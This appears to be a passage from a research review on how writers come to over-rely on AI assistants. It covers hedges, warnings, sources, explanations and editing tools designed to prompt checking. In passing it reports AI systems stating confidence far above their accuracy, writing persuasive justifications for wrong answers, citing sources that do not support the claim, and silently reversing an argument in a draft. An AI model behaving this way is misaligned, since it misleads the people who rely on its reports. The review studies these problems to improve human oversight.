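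The experiment's conditions probably favoured the warning, because people had already thought about each question and saw the warning only four times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues expect longer use to cause alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. They also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance.

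General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. In one study from that review, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments with biased suggestions. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants generally found advisory paragraphs credible, rating their trust at 3.94 out of 5 on average, but this average combines different disclaimer conditions, so it cannot show whether any disclaimer reduced trust.

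### Hedging particular answers

A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", can raise p for one answer without changing it for the others. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, where 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023, and four were right and four wrong. One of the three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

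The group that saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges. The group that saw impersonal hedges answered 67.9% correctly, which was not significantly better than the group that saw none. People without AI did best, at 74.2%, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time. Among people without AI, 93% said they had searched the web for a typical question, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers.

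The researchers also looked separately at the questions the AI got right and the ones it got wrong. Because each question had only two possible answers, the accuracy figures convert directly into rates of overreliance and underreliance.

| Answers that people saw | Followed wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 56.4% | 7.8% |
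| First-person group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 16.9% |

People without AI gave the same wrong answers 35% of the time, so even hedged answers did harm when they were wrong.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have the stronger effect, which is true of the groups' overall results, but the table suggests that the two kinds of hedge worked differently. Participants distinguished more between hedged and unhedged answers when the hedges were impersonal. The first-person group was more sceptical even of unhedged answers, as if "I'm not sure" had acted partly as a warning about the whole system. Participants' explanations fit this reading. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, and the first-person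 group was less willing to use the system. The impersonal wording might therefore be the better guide for a writer deciding which sentence to look up. This is a tentative reading of an exploratory analysis, and the estimates come from separate statistical models.

The hedges were random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. They could still help because half the answers were wrong, which often justified extra doubt. Compared with unhedged answers, a first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the AI was right. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, random first-person hedges would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of its answers were wrong, and impersonal hedges only if more than about 43% were. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, both kinds of hedge would make people less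 accurate.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those beginning "I am certain it's". People therefore pay attention to such phrases, so the phrases need to be accurate. In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends first-person hedges but warns that such remedies can backfire, so developers should test them with their own users.

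### Why hedges must track errors

Suppose a draft contains 100 factual claims, 20 of which are wrong, and the assistant hedges 30 of the 100. The writer looks up every hedged claim and nothing else. Each check takes three minutes and always finds the error if there is one.

| | Hedges cover most errors | Hedges fall at random |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 30 hedged claims | 16 | 6 |
| Errors among the 70 unhedged claims | 4 | 14 |
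| Chance that a hedged claim is wrong | 53% | 20% |
| Chance that an unhedged claim is wrong | 6% | 20% |
| Checking time per error found | 5.6 minutes | 15 minutes |

In both cases she spends 90 minutes checking, but four errors remain in the draft if the hedges are informative and 14 if they are random. Random hedges help her no more than choosing 30 claims at random would, and she may even be worse off than with no hedges if she takes the other 70 claims for safe. Underreliance also depends on where the hedges fall. If she deletes the hedged claims to save time, she loses 14 sound claims when the hedges are informative and 24 when they are random.

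A model's output can include a statement of confidence, but this statement is generated text like the rest. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. Reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards preferred answers, can also make models' confidence less accurate, according to research from 2025 and 2026 cited in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026).

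Recent models differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on question answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. A writer who trusted its stated confidence would expect two errors in 100 answers and might reasonably skip the checks, but about 18 of the answers would be wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the test buried the relevant evidence. In that harder version, the six companies' models gave 167 wrong answers. They stated a confidence above 80% for 120 of these and below 50% for only 15. Someone who checked only the answers below 50% would have caught 9% of the errors.

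*ConfidenceBench* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It tested 15 models on 200 questions and scored their confidence by the average squared gap between the probability they stated and the outcome. Two models scored better than the human tester, but several scored worse than a calibrated-random baseline, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Newer models were not always better than older ones, so a writer can't assume that an update has made an assistant's hedges more informative.

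Models' estimates of their own success can be much further off on unusual tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled 10%. The gap probably overstates the model's general overconfidence, because choosing conjectures by its own estimates favours those it overestimated its chances on.

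A writer could correct for overconfidence alone fairly easily, by learning to read "98%" as 82%. That correction doesn't help if a model's stated confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of guessing an author's age, stated confidence was uninformative or misleading for five of six models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence was uninformative in all seven frontier models that its research programme tested. The same paper notes that the probabilities a model assigns while generating an answer separate right from wrong answers much better than its stated confidence does.

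Assistants might therefore hedge better if developers based the hedges on these internal probabilities. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, explanations worded to match a model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. But shading individual words, as Bo and colleagues did, is a crude way to use the probabilities, because a word can have a low probability when the fact is right but the model could have phrased the sentence in many ways. Passi and colleagues report that such highlighting more than doubled people's accuracy in researching cars when the model made mistakes, but did not help programmers with code suggestions. Programmers did benefit when the shading instead marked code they would probably need to edit.

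### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people answers that a fictional AI called Theta gave to hard factual questions with two possible answers each. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. An explanation here means supporting detail for the answer, not an account of how the model produced it. Each person saw all the combinations.

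| What came with the answer | Followed wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation only | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Sources only | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. This was because the researchers asked ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and it wrote a fluent justification every time. The presence of an explanation therefore didn't indicate whether the answer was right. When an answer came with only an explanation, participants rated how well Theta had justified it at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

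Sources let readers compare an answer with something outside it. When answers came with sources only, the same rating was 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones. People also spent longer on wrong answers with sources than on wrong answers without them (1.39 minutes compared with 0.89). In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it.

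Some explanations also contained information that people could use to check the answer. Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is just under half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent. Because only three explanations were contradictory, differences between the questions may account for some of this gap. People still usually agreed with Theta when its explanation was contradictory, even though the texts were under 180 words. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions.

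Based on the figures in the table, people get more answers right with sources alone if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, and more with both sources and an explanation if it is right more often. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, then with an AI that is right 90% of the time they would get 74% of answers right with both and 69% with sources alone. Adding an explanation can therefore improve people's accuracy overall while making them more likely to accept the AI's errors.

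Some explanations, like the highlighted path through the maze, are designed to help people check AI output. Passi and colleagues describe research in which people found 50% more mistakes in AI-generated summaries when the AI also listed possible flaws in them. But they also warn that explanations meant to help with checking can seem convincing even when they contain contradictions or fabrications.

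### Links that nobody opens

In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source link. People opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The links may not have caused the whole difference, because more careful people may open more links. Even after opening a link, people accepted most of the wrong answers.

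Self-reports can overstate how often people check sources. In the medical experiment, participants said they had used the linked sources in 64% to 72% of cases, but the software recorded clicks in only 31% to 35%. Some people may have counted reading the list of links as using the sources. One wrote that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

An unopened link can also reassure people without good reason. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although 68% of those answers were wrong. All of these sources were real and relevant. Assistants also cite documents that do not exist or do not support the claim, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to research in which citations increased trust even when they supported the claim only weakly.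 A reader who opens an invented link may discover the problem in seconds, but discovering that a real article does not support a claim takes longer because the reader has to find and understand the relevant passage.

Under the checking rule, the reassurance a link gives can cancel out its benefit. In the earlier example of a reference with a 10% chance of being wrong, a five-minute search saved an average of only 2.85 minutes. A link that cuts the search to one minute makes checking worthwhile, unless it also makes the writer think that only 3% of such references are wrong. She then expects checking to save 0.86 minutes, less than the minute it takes, so she doesn't open the link.

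### Testing the remedies on writing

The three main experiments did not test writing. Bo and colleagues used logic questions and bean counts, and the other two used questions with two possible answers. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that in classical reliance studies people accept or override a single recommendation, whereas chatbot users refine outputs and combine parts of them over several exchanges. People did write essays in the research on warnings about biased suggestions, but the problem there was slant, not factual error.

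*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists 18 studies, two of which used tasks especially close to writing. Ashktorab and colleagues planted false content in material that people were producing from a source, and recorded whether participants copied, extended, edited or corrected the AI's text. Liu and colleagues inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's responses for tasks that included summarising an article. Recording edits, as Ashktorab and colleagues did, would let researchers find out whether a hedge leads a writer to look up a claim or just reword it.

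Hedges raise another difficulty in writing, because the assistant's output may become part of the document. An applicant can't send a cover letter that says, "I'm not sure, but it seems I managed twelve people." If she deletes the hedge because it sounds unprofessional, the employer will read an unverified claim as a statement of fact. The assistant would have to put the hedge beside the draft, where she can act on it without removing it from the text.

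## Editing tools built to make writers check or rewrite

An applicant can delete a hedge from generated text without looking anything up. Some researchers have therefore changed the steps of writing with AI, for example by making people state a view before the AI writes anything, or by generating text too rough to use as it stands. Designers call such steps friction. They take time and effort even when the text is sound, so they need to help people catch more errors. Several studies of these tools measured outcomes such as how much people edited or whether the text felt like their own, rather than how many errors they caught.

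### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think, such as a checklist or a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one.

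In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared immediately. The forcing designs added a step:

- *On demand:* the suggestion appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- *Update:* the person answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- *Wait:* the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
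|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct on questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on these questions than those who had no AI. For the full decision, including the substitute, it fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an independent first answer to a half-minute wait.

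Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people with forcing designs got about 67% of the other questions right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. At those rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages, and the gap between 67% and 72% may be due to chance.

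Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the evidence for this trade-off is fairly weak. On five-point scales, people with forcing designs rated their trust at 3.72, compared with 3.91 for people without them, and their wish to use the system often at 3.62, compared with 3.78. Neither difference was significant, though people with forcing designs did find the system significantly more complex. Participants who trusted the AI more or liked the system better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, but this correlation doesn't show that forcing people to think makes them dislike a tool.

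### Writing first and generating later

For a writer, the equivalent of answering first is to write something before the AI does. For *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) built Engage-to-Unlock, an assistant that at first offers guidance but does not write any of the essay. Software looks for a position and a supporting argument in the writer's draft, and a circular indicator fills up as she adds them. When both are complete, she can switch to a mode that generates text.

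Participants wrote at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. They then judged, without AI, eight AI-generated passages about the same sources, four of which misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. The researchers randomly assigned people to write without AI, with an ordinary chatbot or with Engage-to-Unlock. They later recruited a fourth group for a delay-only version, which unlocked text generation when an earlier participant had earned it, regardless of what the current writer had written. In total, they analysed results from 398 people.

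The last row of the table is calculated from the published results.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Delay only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Share of essay matching the AI's replies word for word | n/a | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Flawed passages detected | 45% | 49% | 49% | 53% |

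Stating a position first did not help people find more flaws, and every group missed about half the flawed passages. When people did find a flaw, those who had used Engage-to-Unlock identified its type correctly more often than those who had used the ordinary chatbot (90% against 78%). But the share of all flawed passages that people both detected and classified correctly was not significantly higher with Engage-to-Unlock.

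The Engage-to-Unlock group judged the passages almost five minutes faster than the ordinary chatbot group, with similar accuracy. Su and colleagues suggest that these writers had already done some of the thinking they needed for the second task. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because people who wrote without AI had worked out the entire essay themselves and still took 21 minutes. People who had put more effort into the essay may instead have been keener to finish. The delay-only group spent about as long writing as the Engage-to-Unlock group but judged the passages more slowly, which is evidence against tiredness alone as the cause. However, the researchers recruited the delay-only group separately, so it may have differed in other ways, and a software fault kept 14 of its 94 members from getting text generation when they should have.

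Engage-to-Unlock clearly reduced adoption, largely because many people never asked for generated text. Of the 107 people in that group, nine did not meet the conditions and 52 unlocked the feature but never sent it a request. They still sent the assistant an average of 7.7 prompts, mostly for guidance, compared with 3.4 in the ordinary chatbot group. Copied text fell by a similar amount with the delay alone, so the requirement to state a position may not have been the reason.

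A delay does not ensure that people think before they generate text, though. Sixty people in the delay-only group gained access to text generation before submitting their essays. When they gained access, 38 of them had not yet written a position with a supporting argument, and 16 of those 38 had written nothing.

Putting in effort before an AI generates text may lead writers to edit that text less. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), an AI tailored its writing assistance to passages that participants had highlighted while reading. These participants accepted more of the AI's text, edited less and felt less ownership than the comparison group. They may have seen the draft as a tidier version of their own notes. Editing less is reasonable if the draft fits better, but the AI can still summarize a highlighted passage incorrectly.

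Limiting access to AI is a blunter way to make people do more of the writing themselves. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 students to write a short essay with no AI, with unlimited access to a chatbot, or with at most three prompts. Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. If the limit had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 31% of the time.

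More students would not fully solve the problem, because the limited chatbot also gave short, general guidance instead of full answers, and any difference could come from that instead of the cap. Students with limited access also used a larger share of their prompts for major revisions (35%), but this was only about seven of roughly 20 prompts. Average grades were between 88% and 90% in all three groups. The graders used seven criteria, including organisation and voice, but not factual accuracy. The pilot measured ownership, prompting and essay quality, so it cannot show whether students with limited access caught more of the chatbot's mistakes.

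### Suggestions too rough to use

Fluent text gives a writer little reason to change it, so *Ai.llude* (Zhou and Sterman, 2024) introduces an editor that can offer deliberately rough suggestions. Pressing Tab opens a menu with two options. Suggestion A is an ordinary continuation of the story. Suggestion B is a set of four short, unrelated fragments: a turn in the plot, a detail of the setting, a minor event in the background and a joking continuation. For a passage about Alice sitting bored on the riverbank, the fragments describe a creature with a magical book, Alice resigning herself to the monotony, a squirrel on her lap and a bank covered in wildflowers. The editor inserts the suggested text in purple and keeps the writer's own words in black.

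Zhou and Sterman had 27 creative writers, mostly students and recent graduates, spend about an hour on a short story. The menu became available after 15 minutes or 150 words, so everyone had time to form a plan. On average, writers kept 60% of the words in the ordinary suggestions but only 16% in the rough ones. They also made nearly twice as many edits to the rough ones (795 insertions and deletions, compared with 444).

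The words-kept measure overstates how much people rewrote. A writer who keeps one fragment intact and deletes the other three has kept about a quarter of the words but rewritten nothing. The edit count includes new text typed between surviving parts of a suggestion. One participant inserted a long passage about a pager in the middle of an ordinary suggestion and changed only a few of the AI's words. Writers also chose which kind of suggestion to request, so they may have asked for fragments when they wanted ideas and for continuations when they wanted finished sentences.

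This evidence is about editing rather than catching errors, since a short story has few facts to get wrong. The same approach might not help much with a factual report. A writer who receives four rough notes would have to compose the sentences herself, but she could copy an invented date from the notes into her own prose, where it would be harder to recognise as something the AI supplied. The number of edits also had almost no correlation with people's sense of ownership (r = 0.1), so rewriting didn't clearly strengthen it.

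Suggestions can also be too rough. An early version of Suggestion B had no punctuation or capital letters, and pilot testers found it too hard to read. Writers considered even the final version lower in quality than the ordinary suggestions, and Zhou and Sterman say this made them less motivated to request it.

### Keeping track of what the AI changed

Chat-only tools keep the conversation separate from the document. In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace put a chat window beside an editor where both the user and the AI could change the text. They expected this to keep people more involved in the writing. They first tested a prototype with 23 visitors to a museum in Sydney, who wrote very short science fiction stories, 11 using the combined version and 12 using chat alone.

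People with the shared editor more often said the story contained their own words, while people with chat alone tended to say the AI had done most of the work. One chat-only user described the AI's role as "Everything." None of the differences in survey ratings were statistically significant. In a second study, 20 of 25 new participants described an improved version as highly enjoyable, but there was no comparison group.

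Ocampo and colleagues suggest that a shared editor can reduce the risk of overreliance, but their studies measured only self-reported involvement, agency and enjoyment. As in the cover-letter experiment, these reports are not evidence of oversight. Participants' complaints are more informative. One participant was "not quite sure which parts were mine" by the end, and others wanted the software to highlight its changes so they could check them more easily.

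A shared editor may therefore make some mistakes harder to notice. Someone who copies a paragraph from a chat window knows, at least at that moment, which words came from the AI. If the AI edits the document directly, it can reverse a student's argument, as Claude Haiku did in the essay on self-driving cars, without leaving a visible sign. Marking every change would help if the writer reads the marked passages.

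InkSync, the editor described in *Beyond the Chat* (2023), has such tracking built in. Its language model suggests specific edits, which the writer can apply to the document. The system then supports checking in three stages:

1. *Warn* alerts the writer to possible factual errors.
2. *Verify* helps her check an edit.
3. *Audit* shows where the content of the finished document came from.

In the checking rule, a warning raises p for a particular edit, and help with verification should lower c. The audit gives the writer a second chance to catch a claim she accepted too quickly. It could also help people who accept a flawed suggestion and plan to fix it later.

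In a usability study, people using these three stages detected and avoided three times as many factual inaccuracies as people using the editor without them. This is the most direct evidence of better oversight among the studies of writing tools in this section, because it concerns errors that people dealt with while using the tool. However, the ratio does not show how many errors remained, since a threefold improvement could mean catching three errors in ten instead of one, or nine instead of three. The study also tested the three stages together, so it cannot show whether the warnings alone would have worked as well.

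In an earlier study of InkSync, people edited emails faster and better with its full set of edit-suggesting features than they did manually or with simpler versions. The study did not test the checking stages, but it suggests that building them into an editor that also saves time could get people to accept them.

### Whether writers would put up with it

Writers with a deadline can avoid a feature that slows them down by switching it off, completing its steps without thought, or opening a different chatbot. One Ai.llude participant tried the rough suggestions once and then used only the fluent ones. A writer could unlock text generation in Su and colleagues' tool by typing a position she doesn't hold and one weak argument for it. Welzel and Vincent's live similarity display is just as easy to game.

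Su and colleagues also stopped people from copying text between the experiment and other windows, to discourage them from using outside chatbots. Few writers face this restriction at home or at work, so a voluntary version of Engage-to-Unlock would probably have a smaller effect on how much AI text people use.

Resentment seems to be less of a problem than the objection implies, at least in the short term. People using Engage-to-Unlock reported more effort than people using the ordinary chatbot (5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly more frustration or disruption. However, they received $30 for a session of about an hour and could not choose the ordinary chatbot instead. Employees who have to unlock an assistant several times a day may be less patient.

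The experiments by Buçinca, Su, Zhou, Christenson and their colleagues typically took about an hour or less per person, so they cannot show whether people would keep using the features for months. To find out, a company could introduce such a feature for randomly chosen teams, record how often people bypass it, and check a sample of their documents for errors. Logs of edits alone would not be enough, because a writer used to a compulsory step can complete it without reading anything.

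Forced thinking may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, but the difference depended on the measure. Only this group made significantly better full decisions about the meal on questions the AI got wrong, while both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient.

One answer to the objection is to slow writers down only at risky passages. Suppose a draft has 40 sentences and four errors, three of them in the ten sentences that contain a name, date, figure or quotation. Suppose also that a compulsory check takes two minutes per sentence and finds 80% of the errors.

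| | Check all 40 sentences | Check the 10 risky ones |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 80 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Errors found on average | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Errors left on average | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Minutes per error found | 25 | 8 |

Checking only the risky sentences saves an hour and still finds three-quarters as many errors. Whether the extra 0.8 of an error matters depends on L, so a newsletter and a court filing might need different settings. The food experiment also supports targeting, because forcing appeared to improve accuracy only where the AI was wrong fairly often.

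Most writers may not need a restriction on everything they do. *NIRVANA* (2026) studied students writing essays with unrestricted access to ChatGPT and found that the largest group still wrote mostly on their own. Making every student earn access would inconvenience many who already do what the restriction is meant to encourage. But these students may not have checked the facts they took from ChatGPT, so a step aimed at new factual claims could still help them.

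Software can detect that an edit adds a date or a name without knowing whether it is correct. A tool can therefore require writers to check such edits without relying on the model's stated confidence, which is often misleading. But this approach would miss a one-sided choice of arguments or a grammar edit that swaps "perks" and "cons", because neither adds a new fact. Writers might also assume that sentences without a compulsory check are safe.

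An employer or a court can make a step compulsory so that people can't switch it off, but some will still treat it as a formality, as LoDuca did when he signed the *Mata* brief under Rule 11.
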